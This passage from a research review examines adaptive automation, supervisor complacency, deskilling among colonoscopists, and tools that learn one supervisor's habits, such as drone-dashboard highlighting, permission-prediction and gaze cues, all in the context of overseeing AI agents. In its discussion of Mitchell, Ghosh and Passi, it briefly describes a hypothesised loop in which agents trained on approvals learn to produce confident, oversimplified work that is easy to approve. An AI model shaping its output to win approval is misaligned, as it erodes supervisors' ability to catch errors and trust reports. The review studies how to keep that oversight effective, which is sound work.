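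The automation in this experiment followed a fixed schedule, so O'Hara and Higgins do not count it as truly adaptive. *Teaming with Technology* nevertheless uses the improvement in monitoring to suggest that freeing people "at opportune moments" helps, even though the schedule did not depend on whether a moment was opportune. A simpler explanation is that students had more attention to spare because they had more help.

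Alternating between manual and automatic work does not guarantee awareness either. O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment by Jou, Yenn and Yang in which graduate students shut down a simulated reactor with automation that changed on a schedule. The more time they spent with full automation, the better they performed and the lower their workload, but the less they knew about what was going on. Onnasch and colleagues found the same trade-off.

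The answer also depends on which task an experiment measures awareness of. Suppose Ruth's tool stops asking her about packages whenever she is busy. She has more time for the deletion requests and catches more of the dangerous ones. If a researcher tested her only on deletions, the tool would seem to have reduced her workload and raised her awareness, even though she no longer knew which packages the agent had installed. In Kaber and Endsley's experiment, the improvement in monitoring was also on a task that the automation had not taken over.

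The benefit of adaptive automation may also depend on the kind of work. In an air traffic control simulation by Kaber and colleagues (2005; also reviewed by O'Hara and Higgins), adaptive help worked better for gathering information and carrying out actions than for analysing information and making decisions. That is discouraging for AI oversight, because supervising a coding agent is mostly analysis and decision-making. But this was one experiment with students, and today's software is much better at analysis than the aids of 2005.

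### Good timing or just more help?

To show whether the timing of help matters, an experiment needs a comparison group that gets the same amount of help at moments unrelated to its own needs. Many studies lack such a group. O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment by Wilson and Russell in which performance at controlling four drones improved by 50% when physiological signals triggered help. The comparison was with no help, so help triggered by a timer might have worked just as well. A driving study by Itoh and Inagaki likewise compared three kinds of adaptive collision warning and avoidance with unassisted driving, but not with a version that stayed the same throughout.

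De Visser and Parasuraman (2011) compared adaptive with fixed automation by giving students help in supervising uncrewed vehicles either all the time or only when they had many vehicles to control. Students in the adaptive condition had better awareness and lower workload, although they detected no more targets. This is some of the best evidence that adaptation can reduce the trade-off between workload and awareness. But the adaptive condition also gave less help overall, so help at random moments for half the mission might have preserved awareness just as well.

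Of the three trigger experiments with stricter controls, only the NASA joystick study, which had the simplest task, found a clear benefit from matching help to the person's state. Bailey and colleagues found no significant difference in workload or performance between their brain-based group and its yoked partners. Ruff and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between help triggered by performance and help triggered by a timer. All three studies were small and could easily have missed a modest benefit from good timing.

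The timing of changes in automation can also do harm, because each change interrupts the person. Di Nocera and colleagues had students play Tetris with an aid that showed where the falling block would land. Switching the aid on or off disrupted their play, though the effect depended on how hard the game was. In another experiment that O'Hara and Higgins review, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues found that switching between levels of automation hurt performance when the workload was high. This is a problem for adaptive automation, because people most need help when their workload is high.

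Results vary even between similar tasks. When Cosenzo and colleagues suddenly increased the number of targets in a reconnaissance task, students' ability to detect threats fell less with adaptive automation or no automation than with static automation. Neither kind of automation changed workload significantly. O'Hara and Higgins still conclude that adaptive automation generally improves performance. That is a fair reading of the studies together, but much of the improvement could come from having any automation, whether or not it adapts.

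### How the system hands over a task

If changes can disrupt people, how a system makes them should matter. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested this with 24 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. In four ten-minute sessions, each aviator watched warning lights, answered radio calls, kept a moving circle on target and managed fuel levels. The automation could take over any of the four tasks and performed them about as well as a novice.

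The system used a model to estimate how demanding the current combination of tasks was, rather than measuring the aviators' state, and acted when the estimate crossed a limit. In two of the sessions, it then took over a task or gave one back without asking (a forced handoff). In the other two, it changed the colour of a switch to suggest the handoff and left the decision to the aviator (a voluntary handoff). One session of each kind was "transparent", with an extra panel that showed the workload estimate and the limits, and the other was "opaque", without the panel.

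The software froze the simulation at random moments, and the aviators answered questions about what was happening, what it meant and what would happen next. The table shows their average scores, where 1 is perfect, and their workload ratings after each session.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the current state | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
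| Understanding the situation | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Predicting what comes next | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

The clearest result is that aviators understood the situation better when they controlled the handoffs. They also did better on the radio task. Part of the gain in understanding may come from the questions, because one asked which tasks had recently been automated, and people remember more about switches they pressed themselves. However, aviators scored lower on perceiving the current state when they controlled the handoffs, perhaps because they were busy considering the system's suggestions.

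Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handoffs with opaque displays, but the recommendation on displays is hard to reconcile with their data. Average scores for prediction and multitasking efficiency were much higher with the transparent display, although the researchers state the opposite in their summary. Only the scores for understanding were higher with the opaque display. On this evidence, designers have a reason to let people approve handoffs but no good reason to hide how the system decides.

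The workload ratings barely differed between the four sessions. The study had no session with fixed automation or without automation, so it can compare ways of handing over a task but can't show whether adaptive automation reduces workload.

### Short sessions and light workloads

Most of this evidence comes from students who spent an hour or two in a simulator. Short sessions suit questions about workload, which can change within minutes, but they can't show what happens after a supervisor has watched the same system work well for months. Studies with only 16 or 24 people can also easily miss a real effect, and the effects that do reach statistical significance tend to look larger than they are.

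Workload ratings are also ambiguous when the job is to check someone else's work. Parasuraman and colleagues asked participants for a single number after each mission, and a lower number could mean that the automation had removed a pointless chore or that the person had stopped checking. If Dan began to approve every deletion without reading it, he would probably report a much lighter workload, which would count as a benefit in a meta-analysis. Workload ratings are therefore useful only alongside a measure of how many problems people catch.

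Few studies report that measure for failures of the automation itself, where fixed automation does worst. O'Hara and Higgins searched the literature and found only one experiment that tested whether adaptive automation helps people detect such a failure, a 1996 study of complacency by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy.

The aviator study shows why this gap matters. While the automation managed the fuel, aviators who had approved the handoff spent 12 to 14% of their viewing time on the fuel task, compared with 18 to 33% after forced handoffs. Vogl and colleagues interpret this lower share as a sign of well-judged trust. But they had deliberately set the automation to score only about 80% on the task, and they did not report how many of its mistakes the aviators caught.

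## Does it prevent complacency and loss of skill?

Adaptive automation can reduce complacency for a while, but the version that worked in the 1996 experiment did so by giving people more to do. The same laboratory had earlier studied how quickly people stop checking a machine that does part of their job.

### Complacency within twenty minutes

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments, with 40 people, on how the reliability of automation affects the people who watch it. In the main experiment, participants used a joystick to keep a circle on target and ran pumps to keep fuel levels steady. Software monitored four engine gauges and corrected any that drifted out of range, but participants had to catch the faults it missed.

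*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment with 24 participants. Each ten-minute block contained sixteen gauge faults. In the constant group, the software caught 14 faults in every block for half of the participants and nine in every block for the other half. In the variable group, the number it caught alternated between 14 and nine from one block to the next. Participants had ten seconds to notice each fault the software missed.

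The groups did not differ significantly in the first block. After 40 minutes, the variable group was catching more than 80% of the faults the automation missed, while the constant group still caught few. The same laboratory reports an average detection rate of about 32% under unchanging automation in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a collection of Navy research edited by Morrison (1993). People caught more than 75% of the faults when they watched the gauges without any software.

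When the software's reliability stayed constant, its failure rate had no significant effect on people's attention. People whose software missed seven of every sixteen faults were about as inattentive as those whose software missed two. The researchers attribute this to people forming an early impression of a machine and no longer questioning it unless its behaviour changes.

Complacency can cancel out some of the benefit of better automation. Software that always catches 14 of 16 faults leaves two for the person, who catches about 32% of them, for a total of 14.6. Software whose reliability varies catches 11.5 on average and leaves 4.5, but the person catches about 80% of those, for a total of 15.1. These totals are rough, but Parasuraman and colleagues also found that people and software together caught more faults in the variable condition. A company that measures only how often its agent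 is right could therefore miss a drop in how much the supervisor catches. It still shouldn't make the agent less reliable to keep the supervisor attentive.

Some of the neglect was sensible, because the researchers had told participants that software would handle the gauges and that they should concentrate on the other two tasks. But the instructions can't explain the difference between the groups, because the variable group received the same ones. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught nearly every fault the software missed, however reliable the software was. Complacency in these experiments therefore depended on having something else to do, as a developer supervising an agent usually does.

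Prinzel (2002), in *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations*, describes a follow-up in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre of the screen. People still missed faults when the software's reliability was constant, so poor visibility did not explain the problem. A tool that responds to neglected warnings only by moving them to a better position may therefore achieve little.

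### Giving the task back

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a remedy on the same three tasks over three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second session, participants had to monitor the gauges themselves for ten minutes before the software took over again.

The experiment compared two triggers for returning the task from the software to people. The "model-based" trigger returned it to everyone at the same moment, on the theory that attention would have declined by then. The "performance-based" trigger returned it only to people who had been catching too few of the faults the software missed. In a control group, the software kept the task throughout. The figures in the table come from the earlier account in Morrison's collection, which describes 18 participants who were not pilots.

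| Group | Who watched the gauges in minutes 41–50 | Missed faults caught before | Missed faults caught in the next ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Every participant | About 35% | About 60% |
| Performance-based | Participants who had caught fewer than 57% | About 35% | About 60% |
| Control | The software | About 35% | About 30% |

Ten minutes of manual work roughly doubled detection compared with the control group, but the advantage shrank over the remaining half-hour. Experienced pilots showed a similar pattern from a higher starting point. Their detection fell from about 70% by hand to about 55% with the software, and those who got the task back for ten minutes then did better than those who did not.

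In a further experiment, people got the task back twice in two hours, and detection was significantly better after these returns than before the first one. This makes it plausible that regular returns work better than a single one, but two hours of data can't support the researchers' suggestion that repeated returns could eliminate the problem indefinitely.

The experiment is weaker evidence about which trigger to use. People were catching about 35% on average, so most of the performance-based group probably fell below the 57% cut-off and got the task back at the same time as everyone in the model-based group. A fair comparison would need a group with more people who monitor well, because the performance trigger would not return the task to them.

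It is also unclear why the remedy worked. Participants may have learned what a fault looked like, or regained the habit of looking at the gauges. They may also have become more alert simply because their work was interrupted, which didn't happen in the control group. Another group that switched to a different task for those ten minutes would have helped separate these explanations.

The adaptation that helped gave a third manual task to people who already had two. An interface designed to reduce their workload would have left the gauges to the software. The published accounts don't record whether participants wanted the task back, but people in these simulators were happy to hand work over. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, participants who could automate the joystick task for two minutes at a time switched between manual and automatic control three to ten times in twenty minutes.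 Ruth would probably be annoyed if her tool began prompting her to check packages without help, particularly on a busy afternoon, and if the tool learned from her complaints, it would soon stop prompting her.

People might accept the returns more readily if they could veto them. A later experiment in the collection let some participants refuse to take the gauges back. The early results showed no clear advantage for any version, but the analysis was unfinished. A veto is useful if people refuse only when they are overloaded, but if complacent people refuse most often, it lets them keep the habit that the returns are meant to break.

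Returns to manual control can also be too frequent. In the joystick experiment, participants performed worse in sessions with more switches between manual and automatic control. The difference seemed smaller when they controlled the switches themselves.

The remedy is harder to apply to AI agents because their dangerous mistakes are rarer. The simulator produced sixteen faults in ten minutes, so someone who took over the gauges soon had plenty of practice at spotting them. Someone who reviewed an agent's commands without help for ten minutes might see no dangerous ones. Prinzel describes an air traffic simulation by Thackray and Touchstone in which the automation failed only twice in two hours. Participants responded slowly to the first failure and faster to the second, so even one failure may make people more alert. In real work, however, the first failure may already cause serious damage,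 such as deleting a database.

### Who is prone to complacency?

Some people seem more prone to complacency than others, but only in some conditions. Prinzel reports a NASA experiment in which 40 people did the same kind of simulator tasks with either constant or variable automation. They also filled in questionnaires about their attitudes to automation, boredom and absent-mindedness. People who scored high on "complacency potential", a measure based largely on trust in automation, monitored clearly worse than the others when the automation was constant, but about as well when it was variable.

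People with low scores monitored the constant automation well. The 32% average in the earlier work may therefore combine people who had almost stopped checking with others who were still careful. But if participants were split about evenly among the four combinations of score and automation, the finding comes from roughly ten people.

People with high scores also rated their workload higher, at 57 out of 100 compared with 47. An adaptive system that gives more automation to whoever reports the most strain would therefore give the most to the people who are worst at watching automation.

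People were more vigilant with variable automation, but across all participants, tracking errors were about 70% larger than with constant automation, perhaps because people were taking attention from the joystick to watch the gauges. Anyone who tries to reduce complacency should measure performance on the other tasks too.

In a second NASA study, with 30 people, those who were more confident in their own abilities generally performed better and had lower complacency scores. But when the workload was high, they failed to hand the joystick task to the automation and did worse than the less confident. An adaptable tool, which relies on the user to hand over the task, would therefore fail these people when their workload was high.

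These studies could help designers decide who should get a task back more often, but they did not test tailored schedules. The closest evidence is the one benefit that Bailey and colleagues found for complacency-prone students. A questionnaire about attitudes also can't identify a blind spot, because Ruth might have a low score and still approve every package.

### Three skills that can fade

Complacency can develop within minutes, and people can recover from it almost as quickly. Deskilling is slower, and a person who has lost a skill can't get it back just by paying attention. It helps to separate three skills that a supervisor might lose. Take an engineer who oversees an agent's changes to a database:

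- Manual skill is the ability to do the job, such as writing the change and running it safely.
- Diagnostic skill is the ability to find out what is wrong, such as why half of the customer records have lost their addresses.
- Skill at judging a machine's output is the ability to tell whether the agent's proposed change is safe, even when its explanation sounds convincing.

Oversight depends most directly on the third skill, which draws on the other two. The engineer will find it hard to spot a missing safeguard if they no longer remember what a good change looks like. But the skills can fade separately. An engineer who reviews changes every day may stay good at judging them even as their own coding gets slow, if they later find out which changes failed. If they never hear about the failures, they repeat the same task without learning from it.

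The direct evidence on adaptive automation mostly concerns manual skill over very short periods. The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues describes an experiment in which people did the three simulator tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one task automated for ten minutes, and then did all three by hand again. They repeated this cycle four times. Their performance did not fall significantly after the automation went off. In Morrison's collection, the same laboratory reports that it was 3.75% better on average.

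This shows that brief automation did not disrupt people's work when it ended, but it is weak evidence about deskilling. Ten minutes is too short to forget how to use a joystick, and participants were still learning, so their improvement could have hidden a small loss. Hilburn, who co-authored the task-return experiments, calls the evidence that adaptive automation preserves manual skill preliminary and says it comes mostly from control and monitoring tasks. Showing that adaptive automation protects professionals' skills would require having them work for months with adaptive and fixed automation, then testing them without either.

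### What happens to doctors who use AI

The best evidence on skill after months of AI use comes from studies of colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and a standard measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI systems analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. The systems in these studies did not adapt to each doctor, so the results are evidence about automation in general and apply only indirectly to adaptive interfaces.

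A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the 19 doctors were all experienced. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after adjustment for other factors.

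The review calls this an early signal, which seems about right. The study was observational, so the season, a change in the kinds of patients or some other trend could explain part of the drop. A comparison group of centres that didn't introduce AI would have made the evidence much stronger.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more, so the Norwegian percentages in the table are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

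| Doctors | Before AI | While using AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant deskilling in either group. Their estimate for experienced doctors was a 7% fall in the odds of finding a polyp, with a confidence interval from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The adjusted Polish result was a 31% fall, with an interval from 11% to 47%. The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest, because a fall of about 15% would fit both intervals, if the two measures are comparable.

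Other differences might also explain the results. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian trial also removed the AI before the last phase, while in Poland it had become part of routine practice. A doctor who uses AI for some patients may, out of habit, search less thoroughly when it is absent. That would look like deskilling in the data but might disappear after a few weeks without AI.

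In both studies, doctors had to find growths by eye. This is closest to a test of diagnostic skill, so we can learn little from it about whether they got better or worse at spotting the AI's mistakes. A doctor could find fewer growths without the AI and still be good at rejecting its false markings, or the reverse. A test of how doctors respond to deliberately wrong markings would be more useful for oversight.

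### Learning with the machine's help

People who are still learning face a different risk, that of never acquiring the skill. The Norwegian trial provides some evidence here too. Its inexperienced doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when it began, and their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the gain to persist after they removed the AI, but it did not.

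Once the analysis accounted for differences between doctors, their odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were almost the same as before they used AI. The 36.3% in the table looks like a partial lasting gain because the number of examinations per doctor ranged from 14 to 132 in that phase, and the doctors who did the most had mostly started with higher rates. The doctors seem to have found more polyps with the AI without getting better at finding them by themselves. Some doctors did so few examinations that the trial could have missed individual gains or losses.

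A smaller study suggests the opposite. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI performed better in later examinations. With so few doctors, differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result. If the result is real, the stage at which people get help may matter. Complete beginners might learn from the AI's markings what a polyp looks like, while doctors who have already done hundreds of examinations might only learn to wait for the markings.

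Neither study randomly assigned trainees to learn with or without AI, and neither was about supervising agents. But they show that performance with help and performance afterwards are separate results, so a tool that records only performance with help can't show whether someone is learning.

### Does overseeing agents wear down the supervisor?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has four main steps, and the evidence is weaker for the later ones.

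1. Supervising an agent well takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work.
2. Using AI reduces the practice that keeps these abilities strong, so they decline.
3. People whose abilities have declined rely on shortcuts and approve things they haven't properly checked.
4. If developers train agents on those approvals, the agents learn to produce work that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. This makes careful checking even less likely.

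The first step is hard to dispute, and decades of research on automation support it. Some of the evidence for the second comes from measurements, but in other kinds of work. The paper cites the Polish colonoscopy study and an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. Weaker connectivity while someone has help doesn't show that they have lost an ability. The paper also cites developers' and a doctor's accounts of their own experience, which may be accurate but can't show how common the problem is.

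Studies of how people supervise agents are relevant to the third step. In one by Dhanorkar and colleagues, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts weaken oversight, but a skilled and busy person might take them on their first day with an agent, so they don't show that skill has declined. The drop in refusals over a session in Anthropic's experiment doesn't show it either, because the drop may be due to tiredness, which a person can recover from overnight.

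The paper presents the fourth step as a potential feedback loop and does not measure it. Developers could weaken the loop by checking approvals against an independent measure of whether the work was right, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone must authorise as they happen. This is a good reason to expect supervising agents to be harder, but it doesn't show that a year of doing it makes someone worse at it. To find out, researchers could test how well supervisors catch agent mistakes before they start and again months later, and compare them with similar people who kept doing the work by hand.

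The argument is plausible, and companies can take cheap precautions before it is proven. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that supervisors regularly do the underlying work without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted tasks. This resembles the ten-minute return of the gauges, but over weeks. The laboratory result supports this practice as a remedy for complacency. It's reasonable to guess that it also preserves skill, but this hasn't been shown.

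### When adaptation removes the practice

An adaptive tool can respond to a low score by giving the person more help or less. In the 2009 experiment with uncrewed vehicles, people who noticed too few changes on the map got more help from software, which improved their performance while the help was on. In the 1996 experiment, people who caught too few gauge faults got less help, which improved how well they watched the automation afterwards. A designer who wants both benefits has to decide which response a low score should trigger.

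Giving more help is the more natural choice, but it could speed up deskilling. Suppose Ruth's tool scores her separately on deletions and packages, and tells her whether a request is dangerous whenever her score for that kind is below 75%. She catches 95% of the dangerous deletions but only 40% of the malicious packages, so she judges every deletion herself and the tool gives her the answer on every package. If she handles 100 requests of each kind a month, after six months she has had practice judging 600 deletions, which she already did well, and no packages.

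Meanwhile, if the tool measures Ruth's score while it is giving her the answers, she might catch 95% of malicious packages and appear to have overcome her weakness. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors would also have looked much better if someone had judged them only by the examinations they did with AI. Ruth's weakness will show when she loses the help, perhaps because the tool fails or she moves to a team that doesn't use it.

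Following people's preferences can have the same effect. In a paper in Morrison's collection, Morrison, Cohen and Gluckman suggested that automation should take over the harder or less rewarding tasks, because pilots tend to prefer the easier or more rewarding ones. Such automation would be easy to accept and cause little disruption, but it would also take away the tasks pilots most need to practice. They also proposed making tasks more equal in difficulty so that pilots would stay involved in all of them, which is safer for skill.

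Adapting to workload creates a less obvious version of the problem. A system that helps at busy times and returns the work at quiet times gives people plenty of manual practice, but nearly all of it on easy cases. An engineer might write simple database changes by hand every week but never handle one during an outage, when several things are going wrong at once. As Bainbridge pointed out, those are the moments when a person has to take over from the machine.

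This is not a reason to withhold help from people who need it. A malicious package does the same damage whether or not Ruth learned something from approving it, and some skills aren't worth keeping once a machine does the job reliably. The risk is greatest when help replaces the person's own judgement, concentrates on their weakest area and is always on, even though they may later have to work without it.

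Ruth's tool could avoid this by letting her judge some packages before it shows her the answer, and by basing her score only on those. It would do this only when she isn't overloaded. The tool would still check each package itself before installing it, so her mistakes would do little harm. Real malicious packages are rare, but seeded test cases would give her enough to practise on. She would get more prompts than she does now and would probably like the tool less.

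## How does an interface learn one supervisor's habits?

A tool can give Ruth practice on packages only if it has detected that packages are her weakness. What it detects depends on which of her actions it records and what its designers count as success. Two recent designs differ greatly in both. One estimates what a person already knows and highlights what they seem to have missed. The other predicts how a person would answer a permission request, so that software can answer for them.

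### Choosing what to highlight

Klößner and colleagues designed a highlighting system for someone who watches four delivery drones on a dashboard. Each drone has eight icons, showing things like battery level, wind speed and whether its rotors work. Nobody can watch all 32 icons at once, and highlighting every possible danger would overwhelm people. The system therefore uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, gets a score after each one and gradually comes to favour actions that lead to better scores.

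The program practises on a simulated supervisor. For each icon, the simulation keeps track of three things:

- the true value, such as 0 for a rotor that has stopped
- the value the supervisor believes, such as 1 if they think the rotor still works
- whether the icon is highlighted

At the start, all the supervisor's beliefs are correct. Each step of the simulation then runs like this:

1. The program chooses which icons to highlight.
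2. The drones fly on, and some of the true values change.
3. A model of human gaze picks one icon for the supervisor to look at. Highlighted icons have a better chance.
4. The supervisor's belief about that icon becomes correct. Their beliefs about the other 31 stay as they were, so they gradually go out of date.

The program then gets a score, which is never above zero:

score = −(sum over all icons of weight × error in belief) − 500 × number of highlights

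The weights reflect how much each value matters. A rotor has a weight of 100 and the distance to the drone's destination has a weight of 1. If a rotor stops and the supervisor doesn't know, the program loses 100 points at every step until they look. It also loses 500 points for every step it shows a highlight, so a highlight is worth showing only if it gets the supervisor to look much sooner.

The table shows this calculation for a stopped rotor. The chances that the supervisor looks are invented, and the sums leave out the training method's discount on later penalties. Including the discount would not change which option has the lower penalty.

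| | Chance of looking, per step | Average steps until they look | Cost of the wrong belief | Cost of the highlight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlight | 4% | 25 | 2,400 | 0 | 2,400 |
| Highlight, responsive supervisor | 50% | 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Highlight, unresponsive supervisor | 10% | 10 | 900 | 5,000 | 5,900 |

The highlight makes the unresponsive supervisor two and a half times as likely to look, but the program still scores better without it. Klößner and colleagues report that the program tends not to highlight an icon if the simulated person is unlikely to look at it or if the penalty for highlighting is too high. If designers fitted the gaze model to someone who tends to ignore rotor warnings, the program might therefore show that person fewer of them. The researchers also warn of the opposite problem, that a program may highlight so often that it distracts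 people.

The simulation also assumes that a supervisor who looks at a reading understands it. In one example, a drone was flying in dangerous wind while one of its rotors recovered from a fault. The program highlighted the rotor, and the simulated supervisor looked at the wind speed and then at the rotor. The program then removed the highlight and left the wind speed unmarked, although the wind was still dangerous. Leaving it unmarked makes sense if the supervisor has understood the danger and is dealing with it, but a real person might read the number and think nothing of it, as Ruth does with package names.

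So far the evidence consists of examples. After training, the program often highlighted critical situations, but it sometimes showed nothing when a highlight would probably have helped. Klößner and colleagues give no figures comparing the program with fixed rules and have not yet tested it on real people.

Personal tailoring is also still a goal. The gaze model was trained on recordings of people doing the drone task, so it predicts where a typical person will look. With an eye tracker, the system could track which icons Ruth had not looked at recently, but it would then be adapting to her temporary state. To adapt to her lasting habits, it would need a gaze model fitted to her, which the design allows because designers can swap gaze models.

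### Predicting the answer to a permission request

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts whether a user would let an agent share a piece of personal data with another tool, such as a passport number with a travel-booking service. The researchers recruited 205 people online and asked each 20 permission questions about imaginary tasks. For each piece of data, participants could choose to share it always, share it this once, refuse this once or never share it.

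Suppose the system has to predict whether Ruth would share her tax number with a banking tool:

1. An algorithm looks for people whose earlier answers resemble Ruth's and checks what they chose. Shopping sites recommend products in much the same way. The system keeps only the predictions in which this algorithm is most confident, which cover about a third of requests.
2. A language model receives those predictions along with Ruth's own past answers, her age group, education and gender, and what she has said about privacy and her use of AI.
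3. The language model predicts "allow" or "deny" and states how confident it is.

Wu and colleagues tested the system on answers they had kept out of its training data. They counted only "always" and "never" answers and excluded people who had given very few of these, which left 7,563 decisions by 181 people.

| What the system had | Share of requests it decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No past answers from the user | 100% | 66.9% |
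| The user's answers to 1–4 questions | 100% | 77.7% |
| The user's full history (4–16 questions) | 100% | 85.1% |
| Full history, high-confidence predictions only | 25.9% | 94.4% |

A few answers from the user help a lot. Without any history, the system scored 66.9%, slightly below the 69.3% it would have scored by always allowing sharing, since participants allowed it in 69.3% of the decisions. Always allowing sharing, however, would have exposed everything people wanted to keep private. The system without history wrongly allowed about 31% of the requests that users would have refused, and with the full history it still allowed about 15%.

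The system reaches the 94.4% figure by deciding far fewer requests. Out of 100, it would answer about 26, get one or two of them wrong, and leave the other 74 to the user. That may be a reasonable tradeoff, but it removes only about a quarter of the prompts.

Accuracy here means agreement with what the user would have chosen, and users often chose badly. Nine in ten participants granted access to data the task didn't need in at least 15% of the requests they saw, and only 3% never did. When participants mistakenly believed a task needed certain data, they shared it about 78% of the time. A system that predicted these people perfectly would share the same data and score 100% for accuracy.

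The prediction test may also have left out the requests that a supervisor most needs to refuse. Wu and colleagues included requests for unnecessary data in a quarter of the permission questions, but they say that most of their analyses used only the requests for necessary data. If the prediction test did the same, its results don't show how the system handles unnecessary requests.

People's answers also depended on how the agent behaved. When the agent requested only data the task needed, 17% of participants never chose "always share". This rose to 26% when it also made unnecessary requests. Approvals from a month when the agent made no mistakes might therefore overstate what the user would approve after it starts making them.

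Prediction accuracy varied widely between people, averaging 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth of users and 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth, who had shorter histories and tended to be less consistent from one area of life to another. One person was happy to share data about travel and health but usually refused for finance and shopping. The system predicted that person's decisions correctly only 49% of the time, apparently because it applied the pattern from one area to another. Drawing such distinctions is often good judgement, even though it makes a person harder to predict.

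### What can a tool learn from?

The two designs learn from gaze and past answers. Other tools use clicks, stated preferences or measured errors. Ruth's habit with packages would show up in all of these records. She glances past the package name, never opens the details, approves quickly and, if asked, says she would like fewer package prompts. But someone who knew that the packages were safe might do the same, so a tool needs a signal that distinguishes the two people.

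#### Gaze

Gaze data is available before a person acts, and it can reveal a lack of checking. In *RelEYEance*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used eye movements to estimate how much people relied on an AI's suggestions in a monitoring task. They argue that outcomes alone may not show whether people checked the suggestions properly. For example, someone who accepts a correct suggestion without reading it gets the same result as someone who verified it.

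More looking doesn't always mean better supervision, though. In *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026), participants protected a simulated military convoy with three drones, and those who looked longer and more often at critical parts of the screen tended to perform worse. One explanation is that people kept checking the convoy's health because it was falling.

Their tool used gaze in a simpler way than the drone dashboard. It showed a message or flashing box if a participant hadn't noticed a crucial change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds. This rule was fixed, so someone who habitually overlooked lost drones would get more cues about them. A program that had learned to limit its highlights might show that person fewer.

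The 25 participants, mostly students with military training, each did one trial with the cues and one without. Overall, they scored higher with the cues, but the difference appeared only among those who had the cues in their second trial. The cues and practice may have helped by about the same amount, in which case the two effects would add up when the cues came second and cancel out when they came first.

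#### Clicks and other activity

Clicks are easy to collect, but people tend to click on what a tool puts in front of them. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes the system that ranks security incidents for analysts who use Microsoft Defender. The researchers estimate that analysts opened the details of incidents in its top ten 5.8% more often than they would have if the list were sorted by severity. They caution that an incident's position on the screen affects how often people open it, so the figure doesn't measure the incident's value.

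Users kept the default order in 97.4% of sessions. The ranking may be good, or people may not bother to change it. A system that learned from clicks from these sessions could end up learning from its own earlier rankings.

Even hard work can be a misleading sign of careful supervision. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing AI agents ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. An interface that scored supervisors by how many tests they ran, or how sure they felt, would have rated many of them as careful.

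#### Dismissals and silence

A supervisor may dismiss a warning because it is false, badly timed, or correct but misunderstood. A supervisor's silence is even harder to interpret. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people using a web-browsing agent. People stepped in to fix mistakes, to add preferences they hadn't mentioned, or to help when the agent got stuck on an awkward page. The researchers then trained models to predict when a user would step in, so that the agent could ask for input only at those moments.

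The best model predicted 85.3% of steps correctly, the same share as a rule that always predicts no intervention. The rule scored that high because people stepped in on only about 15% of steps. Unlike the rule, the model did predict some interventions. Its published scores imply that it caught 8 of the 37 in the test, with 8 false alarms.

Huq and colleagues also sorted users into four groups by how often and when they intervened, and trained a separate model for each of three groups. They left out the fourth, the "hands-off" users, because its data contained no interventions. A model that accurately predicted these users would never ask them anything. That is fine if they didn't intervene because the agent did everything right, but they may have stopped paying attention, and the record of interventions can't distinguish the two cases.

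#### Stated preferences

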